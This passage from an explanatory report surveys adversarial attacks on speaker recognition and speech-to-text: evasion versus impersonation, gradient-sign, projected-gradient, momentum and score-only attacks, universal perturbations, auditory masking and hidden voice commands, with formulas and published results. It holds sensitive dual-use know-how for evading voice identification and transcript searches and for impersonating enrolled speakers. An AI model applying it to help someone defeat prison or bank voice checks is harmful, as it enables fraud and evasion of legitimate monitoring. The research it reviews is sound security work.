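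"Evader" avoids this confusion and leaves the person's motives open. The evader's opponent is the operator, whoever runs the recognition system, which could be a prison, a bank, or a stranger running free software on a podcast. The international vocabulary standard for biometrics, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), has a similar term, "biometric system operator". It calls someone who tries not to match their own stored record a "biometric subversive concealer", which defines the evader as the offender.

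Papers also define "targeted" differently. Lan and colleagues call every attack on speaker verification targeted, because the system can only answer yes or no. Kamel and colleagues use the word for impersonation and call an attack untargeted if it makes the system reject a legitimate user. A "targeted attack on verification" may therefore be meant to get someone into an account or, in some papers, to keep someone from being recognised.

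### Losing a match and gaining one

Suppose a system accepts a match at a cosine score of 0.6 or more, a realistic threshold given that Chen and colleagues set theirs between 0.23 and 0.82 for the twelve networks they tested with cosine scoring. A genuine speaker who scores 0.75 must lower that score by just over 0.15 to escape recognition. An impostor who scores 0.05 against the same enrolled voice must raise it by 0.55, more than three and a half times as much.

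Direction matters as well as distance. If embeddings of 192 numbers pointed in random directions, the scores between them would have a standard deviation of about

1 / √192 ≈ 0.07

If voice embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, a score of 0.6 would be more than eight standard deviations above the average of 0. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, but very few directions match any one person's voice. An impostor has to move their embedding into that small region, while an evader can move theirs almost anywhere else.

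A method that hides a voice may therefore be useless for getting into someone else's account. Suppose a program lowers the genuine speaker's score from 0.75 to 0.10. If an impostor uses it on their own voice, their score may change from 0.05 to 0.00 or 0.10, and the bank will still reject them. The bank would also reject a customer who used the program on a call.

A prisoner who uses someone else's PIN has to get past two checks, because software such as Investigator Pro runs both verification and identification. If he disguises his voice, the software may fail to identify him but still report that the caller isn't the PIN's owner. To pass both checks, he would have to sound like the owner and unlike himself.

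*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) offers a neat way to write this down, which works equally well for voices. It gives each attack a set M of people to match and a set D of people to avoid matching. With e′ as the embedding of the altered audio, r as a stored reference and θ as the threshold, the attack succeeds if

cos(e′, r) ≥ θ for everyone in M, and cos(e′, r) < θ for everyone in D

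For plain evasion, M is empty and D contains only the speaker. For plain impersonation, M contains only the victim and D is empty. A bank fraudster whose own voice is on a watchlist needs the victim in M and themselves in D.

*Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) describes audio that an attacker optimises to match many enrolled people, without choosing a victim or having a recording of one. This is a borderline case of impersonation, because the attacker doesn't care whose account they get into.

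How much the required result matters is clear from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They enrolled ten people in an open-set identification system built on ECAPA-TDNN, and attacked it with full access to its insides. No sample could move by more than 0.002. With a single computed step, they got these results for recordings of the enrolled speakers:

| Result required | Best success rate after one step |
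|---|---|
| The system rejects the speaker as unknown | 83.9% |
| The system accepts the speaker as any other enrolled person | 41.6% |
| The system accepts the speaker as one randomly chosen enrolled person | 9.7% |
| The system accepts the speaker as the enrolled person they least resemble | 0.3% |

With five smaller steps instead of one, the best version of every attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. For attackers with full access to the system, a few more calculations almost erased the difference between the attacks. That difference probably matters more to attackers without full access, but this experiment didn't test that case.

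The gap between evasion and impersonation also depends on the threshold. In the same team's verification test, with a threshold of 0.42, a one-step attack made the system reject 68.7% of genuine recordings and accept 56.9% of impostor recordings. The gap is much smaller here because the scores have to move similar distances to cross the threshold. In the example, the genuine speaker's score would have to fall by 0.33, from 0.75, and the impostor's would have to rise by 0.37, from 0.05. A bank that raises its threshold to keep impostors out therefore makes evasion easier.

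### Mimics, recordings and clones

Imitating a target's voice gives human impersonators little advantage against speaker recognition. In a study that Kamel and colleagues cite, professional impersonators raised a system's false-acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) relays a similar finding that mimics raised their average score but did not exceed the target speaker's. Their chances improved if their natural voice already resembled the target's. In *Tubes Among Us* (Ahmed, Wani and colleagues, 2022), twelve volunteers watched videos of celebrities until they felt ready to imitate them. Their attempts succeeded 6.2% of the time on average, and seven of the twelve never succeeded.

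A replay attack plays the system a recording of the victim's own voice. Turner points out that people broadcast their voices in daily life, and that an ordinary phone can both record a voice and play it back. By contrast, copying a face well enough to fool a system is likely to take advanced printing or a 3D model. Researchers showed in the 1990s that replay could get past early verification systems. However, the attacker has only the words the victim happened to say, which is a problem if the system asks for a new phrase.

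Voice cloning lets an attacker say any sentence in a victim's voice. Text-to-speech software generates the speech from text, and voice conversion makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's. A speaker verification system has little defence against a good clone by itself, because it is trained to measure how similar two voices are. Operators therefore add a detector that judges whether the speech came from a live person. An impostor then needs both a high similarity score and speech that the detector accepts as live.

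ASVspoof is a series of public contests that test how well such detectors work. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, report that the attacks "significantly compromise" the organisers' baseline systems and that the contestants' systems did much better. The test recordings included sixteen kinds of attack, including text-to-speech, voice conversion and, for the first time in the series, adversarial perturbations. The organisers also passed both real and fake speech through audio compression to imitate transmission and storage, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025).

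Training data made a large difference in one entry to the 2024 ASVspoof5 contest for detecting fake speech. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal error rate of 14.33% in the closed condition, which limited entrants to the organisers' training data. The rate was 2.59% in the open condition, which allowed outside data and pretrained models. At that threshold, a bank that received 100,000 genuine calls would wrongly flag about 2,590 of them. Speech generators have improved since 2024, so neither figure is a safe estimate for today's clones.

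Turner's attack let an adversary impersonate a chosen user on several systems, even with audio of limited quantity and quality. He notes that the systems have been updated since. The best-known frauds are weaker evidence about verification software. In one, a company director's cloned voice helped criminals take $35 million through a bank in the United Arab Emirates. The account in Kamel and colleagues describes a phone call and carefully written emails but mentions no voice check, which suggests that the criminals deceived people rather than software.

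An impostor has to get past whichever detectors the operator runs. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on impersonation, lists separate detectors for replayed, cloned and adversarial audio. An evader doesn't need a match, so they may remain unidentified even if a detector rejects the recording. But a call flagged as artificial may attract more attention than an ordinary one.

### Hard cases

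Whispering stops the vocal folds from vibrating, which removes the pitch of the voice. Whispering to avoid a match is evasion, but someone whispering near a sleeping baby may sound exactly the same, so an operator who treats every whisper as evasion will accuse innocent people. ISO/IEC notes that detection software cannot infer a person's intent and that systems may be unable to tell an attack from a badly made recording.

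A pitch shifter alters the whole recording, and anyone listening can hear the change. It can be used for evasion, but its output isn't strictly an adversarial example, because the change is neither small nor computed against a particular system. If it shifts the voice far enough to sound like someone else's, it also begins to resemble voice anonymisation. It is a poor way to get into a particular account, because matching the victim's pitch copies only one feature of their voice.

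Loud background noise may leave the system with too little usable speech to reach any decision. That can be as good as a failed match for an evader, but an impostor needs the system to accept the voice. Unlike a subtle perturbation, noise also makes the conversation harder for the other person to follow. A speaker can also give the system no speech at all by staying silent, which ISO/IEC separately terms a "capture avoidance attack".

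Speaking through a tube changes the voice without any software. Ahmed and colleagues used a computer model to find tubes that would make a speaker pass for particular enrolled people. They needed the system's scores but no recordings of the victims. In the simulations, each speaker could pass for an average of about 500 of 7,205 enrolled people. When volunteers spoke through real tubes, 61.61% of the impersonations the model predicted also worked live.

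The system in that experiment also did a closed-set search, so it had to name somebody. Speech through single tubes had an average cosine score of only 0.34 to 0.43 with the victims' voices, compared with about 0.08 with other people's. A verification system with a threshold of 0.6 would probably have rejected most of it, so the tube might not have been enough to get into someone's account.

Speaking through a tube doesn't reliably hide a speaker's identity either. For their stronger recognition network, Ahmed and colleagues list between 134 and 220 false identifications per tube over 800 clips. If that counts every misidentified clip, the system still named the right person in more than 70% of them. Human listeners judged the tube speech and the victim's speech to be the same person's in only 16% of comparisons, and found 63% of the tube recordings unnatural. Spoofing detectors did worse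 than the listeners because they look for traces of loudspeakers or synthetic speech, and the tube recordings were of a live person talking. The best of five detectors, set to accept all the ordinary live speech, also accepted 77% of the tube recordings. After retraining on tube recordings, it still accepted 19%.

A speaker can also evade recognition by using a clone of a stranger's voice. If the stranger isn't enrolled, this is pure evasion because the set M is empty, and the speaker succeeds if the system doesn't recognise them. If the stranger is enrolled, the same audio also impersonates them, even if the speaker didn't intend it. A prison's records might then list the stranger as the caller, or the cloned voice might trigger a fraud alert at a bank. The speaker usually can't check which voices an operator has stored, so they can't know whether the disguise will make someone else a suspect.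 An invented voice lowers this risk, but in a large enough collection it may still resemble a real person's.

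## Altered recordings that hide who is speaking

To compute a perturbation that hides their voice from the software, an evader has to solve an optimisation problem:

minimise cos(e(x + δ), r), while keeping |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

As before, x is the original recording, δ is the perturbation and ε caps its size. The embedding of the altered recording is e(x + δ), and r is the embedding the operator stored at enrolment. The altered samples must also stay between −1 and 1, because the audio file can't hold values outside that range.

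The evader rarely has r, but other recordings of their own voice are a reasonable substitute. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, instead lowered the cosine between the altered recording and its own unaltered version. Before any change the two recordings are identical, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its slope is zero in every direction. The evader therefore has to begin with a little random noise or compare with a different recording.

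The problem can also run the other way round, with a fixed target score and a search for the quietest change that reaches it. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies of Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, describes attacks that minimise

size of δ + c × (how far the score still is from the target)

where c sets the balance between the two. This suits someone who cares about sound quality, but nothing guarantees that the change stays below a particular cap.

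### One step

One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so changing them at random would not work. Someone with access to the network can instead compute the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each sample rises. They can compute all these rates together by working backwards through the network's calculations, as engineers do to train it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient once. The evader's version is

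x′ = x − ε · sign(∇S(x))

where S(x) is the score and ∇S(x) its gradient. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every sample moves by the full ε, downwards where the slope is positive and upwards where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to increase an image classifier's error, so their formula has a plus sign. The sizes of the slopes drop out because the cap applies to each sample separately, and moving a sample by less than the cap would waste some of the allowance.

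A linear example makes it clear why such small changes matter. Suppose the score were just a weighted sum of the samples, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀. The slopes would then be the weights themselves. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs, and every sample moves by 0.001 in the harmful direction, the score changes by

−0.001 × 0.05 × 16,000 = −0.8

Each sample changes the score by only 0.00005, but all 16,000 changes are in the same direction, and together they would lower a speaker's score from 0.75 to −0.05. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights had the same size, the noise would typically change the score by 0.001 × 0.05 × √16,000, or about 0.006, which is 126 times smaller.

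The linear formula is misleading as a forecast. Tripling the change in the example gives a predicted drop of 2.4, but a cosine can fall by at most 2, from 1 to −1. The formula also implies that a recording twice as long would shift twice as far. Speaker networks average over time, so each sample has less influence in a longer recording, and extra length should help the evader much less than the formula implies.

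The slopes also change along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this on image networks made of many linear pieces joined together. They drew a straight line from an image to its altered version and computed every point where the network switched from one piece to another. If the linear explanation held exactly, there would have been no switches, but they found many, usually more than along a random line. The gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation was false, although the critique *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had called that explanation generally accepted. The sign method had still fooled the network on the altered images they examined. The sum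 in the example explains how tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a real network's score will fall.

Kreuk and colleagues brought the sign method to speaker recognition in 2018. According to a 2022 survey by Kamel and colleagues, their attack cut a system's accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5% on YOHO, a collection of set phrases recorded in an office. It also raised the system's false-positive rate, which concerns impersonation, from 4.88% to 94.63%. Kamel and colleagues add that Kreuk's team did not consider the size of the perturbations, so listeners may well have heard them.

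### Many small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, the obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail on image networks. For an evader, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇S(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls back any sample that has strayed further than ε from its original value. Take a sample that starts at 0.1000, with ε at 0.0010 and α at 0.0004. Two steps bring it to 0.0996 and 0.0992. A third would bring it to 0.0988, which is too far, so the projection sets it to 0.0990. If the slope then changes sign, the next step raises the sample to 0.0994.

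Mądry and colleagues also began from random points within the cap, and for some images repeated the attack from 100,000 different starts. The resulting perturbations were far apart and almost at right angles to one another, yet did nearly the same amount of damage. If speech behaves the same way, an evader could use any of many unrelated sounds. The team also found that larger perturbations resembled the original gradient less, and some pointed partly against it, which is further reason to distrust a single large step.

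Extra steps also help with speech, as the jump in success from one step to five in the *AS2T* experiment showed.

Repetition has a cost, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set out to reduce. Following the gradient closely tends to produce a perturbation that exploits the quirks of one network and fails on others. Their version keeps a running total of past gradients:

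gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇S(xₜ) / ‖∇S(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Gradient sizes vary a lot between steps, so the division puts them all on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep, and Clip does the same job as the projection. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled slopes for one sample over three steps are 3, −1 and 2. Projected gradient descent would move the sample down, then up, then down. The running totals are 3, 2 and 4, all positive, so the momentum method moves it down each time.

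Dong and colleagues tested this on photographs. Against the network they had used for the computation, one step succeeded 72.3% of the time, and both repeated attacks succeeded every time. Against a different network, one step succeeded 28.2% of the time, repetition without momentum 22.8% and repetition with momentum 48.8%. The method is attractive to an evader who can't look inside the operator's system, but the test didn't measure how well it carries over between voice systems.

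### When only the scores are visible

All these methods need the gradient, which a bank or prison won't hand over. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, showed that the scores alone can be enough. Their attack, FakeBob, estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the recording and watching what happens to the score. At each step it submits 50 noisy copies and computes

estimated gradient = 1 / (50 × 0.001) × Σ f(x + 0.001 · uⱼ) × uⱼ

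where f is the quantity that the attacker wants to reduce, uⱼ is the j-th pattern of noise and 0.001 sets how loud the noise is. The 50 patterns are 25 random ones and their exact opposites. If adding a pattern gives a higher value than subtracting it, the estimate leans towards that pattern, and the attacker moves the recording the other way. The remaining steps are the same small, capped sign steps as before.

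The estimate is crude, because a three-second recording has 48,000 samples and 25 random patterns cover only a small fraction of the ways it could change. FakeBob compensates by repeating the estimate many times. With a cap of 0.002, it needed an average of 86 steps, or about 4,300 submissions and 38 minutes, against an i-vector system, a design from before neural networks. Against an even older statistical design, it needed 38 steps, or 1,900 submissions. FakeBob succeeded 99% of the time against both. Against Talentedsoft, a Chinese commercial system, it succeeded every time, with an average of no more than 2,500 submissions.

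Those figures are for impersonation, which is what Chen and colleagues mainly tested. To impersonate someone they also had to work out the system's secret threshold. They started from the score of a rejected recording, raised their guess by a tenth of that score at a time and altered the recording to match, until the system accepted it. An evader can skip this stage, because they only have to keep lowering the score until the system stops naming them. For closed-set identification, Chen and colleagues also give an evasion formula:

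f(x) = max{ S(true speaker) − highest score of anyone else, −κ }

The attack alters the recording until another speaker scores higher than the true speaker by a margin κ. Avoiding a match is usually easier than causing a false one, so evasion by an attacker who can see the scores would probably have succeeded at least as often as impersonation, though the main results don't measure it.

FakeBob is now mainly of historical interest. It attacked i-vector systems, older statistical systems and an early neural design called x-vector, rather than the networks that operators would choose today. More importantly, it needs the system to return exact scores for thousands of queries. Microsoft's Azure service returned only a decision and a rough level of confidence, so Chen and colleagues had to generate their audio on another system and try it on Azure. This worked 26% of the time for open-set identification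 and required far more noise. The attack did show that keeping a network's internals secret gives little protection if anyone can query it freely. Recent work on hiding speakers, such as that of Chen, Guo and colleagues, has mostly returned to computing gradients on a network that the researchers have full access to.

### One perturbation for every sentence

In the linear example, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so the evader could compute it once and add it to all their speech. In real models, gradients vary between recordings but are similar enough that a single perturbation can still work, though less well. Researchers call this a universal perturbation.

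*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) outlines the usual way to compute a single perturbation that works on many recordings. The attacker collects recordings and goes through them in turn. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the system on a recording, the attacker adds the smallest change that makes it work there, then trims the total back to the cap. After enough rounds, the same perturbation fools the system on most of the collection. According to the 2022 survey, this can take an enormous amount of computing. Using the finished perturbation takes almost none, since the evader just adds it to the recording.

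*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) trained a network to produce universal perturbations and showed that they exist for a well-trained speaker model. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) computed a single perturbation that made an x-vector system identify any voice as a chosen speaker's, whatever was said. The method fits the perturbation to the length of each sentence. Training also used simulated room echoes, picked at random at each step, so that the perturbation would still work when played aloud. An evader only needs to avoid being identified, which is easier than making a system name a particular person. They also need a perturbation for only their own voice, which should make the search easier still.

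Kamel and colleagues describe a later universal perturbation against systems that expect a fixed passphrase. It let an impostor get in with the wrong phrase and without any recording of the victim.

Most of the more recent universal perturbations are meant to prevent voice cloning rather than hide the speaker. *CloneShield* (2025) adds one perturbation to a whole group of recordings. Speech cloned from the protected recordings had a similarity of only 0.08 to the real speaker, but the recordings still scored 0.93. This suits people who post videos and want their audience to hear their voice, but speaker-recognition software would recognise them too. *SafeSpeech* (2025) and *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) also target cloning. *SafeSpeech* takes about 10.6 seconds to compute a perturbation for one speaker. The term "voice protection" or a high success rate in such a paper does not mean that the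 protected recording hides its speaker.

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes a method closer to evasion, but the speaker alters the reference recordings instead of the call. Suppose someone publishes interviews in an anonymised voice. An investigator might run that person's social-media clips through the same anonymising software and compare the results with the interviews. If the person had altered the clips before uploading them, the software would produce badly degraded speech and the comparison would fail. This can only help with recordings that the speaker was able to alter beforehand, so it would not help against a voiceprint that a jail takes at booking.

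### What counts as barely audible

Because the cap only approximates what people can hear, researchers add other measures, and the commonest is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher figure means a fainter perturbation. If every sample moves by 0.001, the perturbation has a power of 0.000001. Speech with a typical level of 0.05 has a power of 0.0025, which is 2,500 times as much, so the SNR is 34 decibels. For a quieter speaker with a typical level of 0.01, the same perturbation gives only 20 decibels. FakeBob's recordings averaged about 31.5 decibels against the open-source systems, which means the perturbation had about 0.07% of the power of the speech. The recordings for Azure averaged 6.8 decibels, so the perturbation had about a fifth of the power of the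 speech and would be clearly audible.

The ratio treats all noise alike, wherever it falls. Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ) instead uses a model of hearing to compare the altered recording with the original, and gives a score of up to about 4.5, where higher is better. Engineers designed it to judge telephone networks and speech compression. Perturbations computed to fool a neural network damage a recording differently, so a good score is encouraging but not conclusive. The 2022 survey reports that an attack called FoolHD scored 4.3, compared with 3.48 for an earlier attack.

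Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates how much of the speech a listener could understand. It splits the original and altered recordings into frequency bands and measures how closely their changes in loudness match over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. Scores normally run from 0 to 1. Listeners may notice a change even when STOI is high, because a steady hiss can be obvious and still leave every word clear. Some researchers use a transcription program for the same purpose. When Chen, Guo and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings they had altered with the momentum method, its word error rate rose only from 4.08% to 4.82%.

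In an online listening test of the FakeBob attack, 108 people gave usable answers on whether recordings sounded clean or noisy. They heard noise in 10.7% of the ordinary recordings, 20.2% of those with faint perturbations, and 84.8% of those with perturbations strong enough to work after playback through a loudspeaker. In a second test, with 161 usable answers, people judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They said yes for 54.6% of the pairs with an altered recording and 53.7% of the unaltered pairs. This suggests that the perturbation didn't disguise the voice to human ears, but the test wasn't very sensitive, because listeners missed nearly half of the genuine pairs even when they were unaltered. In another common design, the ABX test, listeners hear recordings A and B and then decide which of the two a recording X is. In one such test of an earlier attack on speaker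 verification, listeners were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Attackers can also hide a perturbation with frequency masking, which Lan and colleagues explain makes a faint sound inaudible next to a louder one, even if people would otherwise hear it. For each short frame of speech, an attacker can calculate how loud a sound can be at each frequency without people noticing it, and keep the perturbation below that level, which changes with the speech. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech* (2026), which alters patients' recordings so that an eavesdropper can't link them to a person, credits Qin and colleagues with bringing masking to attacks on speech recognition.

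### The masked-energy attack

Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification*, used a simplified form of masking against speaker recognition. Their method divides the recording into cells, each covering one frequency band in one 25-millisecond frame, and measures the energy in each. Its reference peak is the highest energy left after setting aside the loudest 5%. It leaves cells more than 20 decibels below that peak (less than 1% of its energy) unchanged and perturbs only the louder ones, where the speech should help to cover the change. Park and Kim write in their conclusion that the method targets low-energy regions, but according to the paper's procedure and formulas, it targets high-energy ones.

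They tested the attack on audiobook recordings of 116 speakers, with full access to three networks. Two were versions of ResNet, a design that began in image recognition, and the other was ECAPA-TDNN. The table gives the equal error rates (EER) for all three networks and the quality scores for the first ResNet. The quality scores for the other two were almost the same.

| Attack | PESQ | SNR (decibels) | EER, ResNet34-L | EER, ResNet34-V | EER, ECAPA-TDNN |
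|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.38% |
| One gradient sign step | 2.61 | 27.6 | 41.67% | 41.67% | 43.16% |
| Projected gradient descent | 2.84 | 29.9 | 43.48% | 40.06% | 41.66% |
| Momentum | 3.69 | 34.9 | 42.78% | 40.40% | 42.29% |
| Masked energy, one step | 3.68 | 34.0 | 42.62% | 42.62% | 43.37% |
| Masked energy, repeated | 3.77 | 38.1 | 44.04% | 42.64% | 42.37% |

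On the two ResNets, the repeated masked attack raised the EER from below 1% to about 43% and 44%. A single plain gradient step, a method from 2014, reached 41.67% on both, and it did slightly better than the repeated masked attack on ECAPA-TDNN. The paper's introduction mentions attack success rates 20% higher than those of conventional methods, but these error rates don't support that claim.

The benefit of the repeated masked attack is better sound quality. It raised PESQ from 2.61 with the single-step attack to 3.77 and made the perturbation about ten decibels fainter, a large difference. Its gain over the momentum method was only 0.08 in PESQ and about three decibels. Park and Kim ran no listening test, so whether people would hear that last improvement is unknown.

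The ECAPA-TDNN baseline also looks odd, because an EER of 6.38% on clean audiobook speech is poor for this network. Chen, Guo and colleagues measured 1.21% for men and 1.64% for women with the same network on recordings from the same audiobook collection. Something about Park and Kim's model or test pairs probably made recognition harder from the start, so the two ResNets are better evidence.

### Reading an error rate near 50%

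An EER of 44% means that, on that network, the altered recordings score much like recordings of strangers, which is strong evidence that the network has no built-in resistance to this kind of change. It does not follow that the attack works 44% of the time, or that the speaker has become almost anonymous.

But the tester has moved the threshold to suit the altered recordings, and an operator would still be using the old one. Two invented cases show how much that can matter. In one, strangers' scores average 0.05 and the altered recordings' scores average 0.08, both in bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. The EER is 44%, and an operator with a threshold of 0.35 would recognise only about 0.3% of the altered recordings. In the other, one altered recording in five keeps its original high score, and the other four score exactly like strangers' recordings. The EER is again 44%, but the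 operator recognises a fifth of the altered recordings, so a prisoner who used this attack on daily calls home would be caught within a week or so.

Small differences in EER near the top of the scale mean little for the same reason. An attack with an EER of 44% may not hide speakers any better than one with 42%.

An EER can also go past 50%. Chen, Guo and colleagues' momentum attack reached 56.74% for men and 53.72% for women on ECAPA-TDNN, the network they used to compute it. Above 50%, the altered recordings tend to score lower than strangers' recordings do, which may not help the evader. Unrelated voices usually have a cosine near 0, so a recording that scores −0.6 against an enrolled person would stand out, and an operator who knew about such attacks could look for scores like that. An evader would probably do better to stop once their score is in the ordinary range for strangers, as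 in the linear example, than to push it as low as possible.

The most important limit of these tests is that they assume a white-box attack, in which the perturbation is computed on the same network that is being attacked. This is the best case for the evader. On a network that had not been used to compute the perturbation, Chen, Guo and colleagues' recordings gave EERs of only about 18% and 19%.

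## Altered recordings that garble the transcript

The perturbation that Chen, Guo and colleagues used against speaker recognition barely changed Whisper's transcripts, so someone who also wants to evade transcript searches has to attack speech recognition separately. A targeted attack makes the software write a sentence the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack only needs to make the transcript wrong.

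A person avoiding keyword surveillance needs only an untargeted attack. If the operator searches for "Maria", the evader succeeds when the software writes any other word in its place, even if the rest of the transcript is perfect. Even a misspelling can defeat a search for an exact word. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, wrote that untargeted attacks on speech are usually uninteresting because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an attacker, which is reasonable if the attacker wants to control a device. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, point out that an untargeted attack would be enough to get hateful speech past an online platform's filter.

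An empty transcript is technically a targeted result, since the attacker chooses it in advance, but it suits an evader just as well.

### Hidden commands and chosen sentences

Early research mostly pursued targeted attacks. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) presented voice commands that phones carried out but people struggled to understand. Its black-box method converted a spoken command into the kind of features that recognisers use, a compact summary of the mel spectrogram, and then back into sound. This removed detail that people rely on but recognisers don't use. The attackers then played the result to the recogniser. If it failed to recognise the command, they kept more detail, and if a person could understand the command, they removed more.

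The tests used three commands and two phones, with loudspeakers about three metres away and background noise in the room. Paid online participants wrote down what they heard.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, obscured version | People, normal version | People, obscured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
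| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The method worked well for "OK Google" but failed for "call 911", which people understood better than the phones did. With full access to a recogniser, the team made commands that listeners couldn't understand. Someone evading transcription on a call needs the opposite, speech that the other person can understand but the software can't transcribe.

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the original speech intelligible. They worked on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser that divides each second into 50 frames. For every frame it gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to a blank. The software turns a sequence of these characters into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Several sequences can produce the same text, so the probability of a text is a sum:

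P(text) = Σ (product of the frame probabilities), over all sequences that reduce to the text

loss(text) = −log P(text)

In a recording of two frames, the network might give "a" a probability of 0.6, "b" 0.1 and the blank (–) 0.3 in the first frame, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all reduce to the text "a", and their probabilities are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15. The total is 0.63, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the total, is 0.46. The text "b" has a total probability of 0.11 and a loss of 2.21.

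Engineers train the network by adjusting its values to lower the loss of the correct text. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the recording. To make the software write "b", the attacker lowers the loss of "b". For an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss of "a" and doesn't care what replaces it. Carlini and Wagner's targeted version was

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × loss(chosen sentence, given x + δ)

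with an upper limit on the loudness of δ. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit and continued, until they could find no quieter solution. They took 100 recordings and aimed each at ten different wrong sentences. Every attempt succeeded, and on average the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or about 2.8% of its amplitude. One recording took roughly an hour of computing.

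Minimising this loss changes the recording more than necessary. If the target is "ABCD" and the software already writes "ABCX", minimising the loss also makes the "A" more strongly an "A", although only the "X" has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore devised a second loss that measures how far the target character's score in each frame is below the highest score of any other character. This loss falls to zero once the target character scores highest. They also gave each frame its own constant c, so that one difficult character did not raise the constant for every frame. The average perturbation fell to 38 decibels below the speech, about 1.3% of its amplitude.

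The easiest target was an empty transcript, which any phrase could be made to produce with a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the speech, or under 0.6% of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner suggest that this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, since an attacker can suppress unwanted sounds in a long recording but has to create new sounds in a short one.

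A single gradient step is fairly effective against speaker recognition. Against DeepSpeech, it could produce wrong transcripts but not a chosen sentence. Repeated steps produced wrong transcripts with less distortion.

### Quieter perturbations and a different use of phase

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used auditory masking to hide chosen sentences in recordings. They took their limits on the perturbation from MP3 compression, which uses measurements of human hearing to decide what to discard. They also computed which parts of the recording best suited each sound of the chosen sentence, to give the attack a better starting point.

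They attacked Kaldi, a widely used research toolkit, with full access to it, and fed the audio files directly into the software. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for ten seconds of audio. In a listening test, nobody made out the hidden sentence, and people understood the original speech as well as before. Yao Qin and colleagues published their own masking attack in 2019. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites both teams for setting limits this way.

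*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) returned to hidden commands, this time attacking the steps before the neural network, where most systems keep the strength of each frequency and discard the phase. Many different sounds have the same frequency strengths. For example, the four samples 1, 2, 3, 4 have strengths of 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83, and so do the same samples played backwards. Reversing many short stretches of a recording therefore leaves the neural network's input nearly unchanged, while a person hears jagged noise. Abdullah and colleagues also randomised the phase directly and added high frequencies that the software filters out.

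They produced more than 20,000 noise-like samples, each within seconds, and report successful attacks on all 12 systems they tried, seven of them commercial. The attacks required no gradients or knowledge of the networks. But the altered audio kept its transcript and, in speaker recognition, its original speaker, so it doesn't protect anyone from being transcribed or identified. The results suggest that an attack can work across many systems when it exploits something they share.

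### Why chosen sentences rarely transfer

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their recordings would fool any recogniser besides DeepSpeech, and their results gave a reason for doubt. Recordings made with the improved loss reliably produced the exact target only when the software picked the most likely character in each frame. With the same network but a different last step, in which the software compared several candidate sentences, the transcript was often close to the target but not identical.

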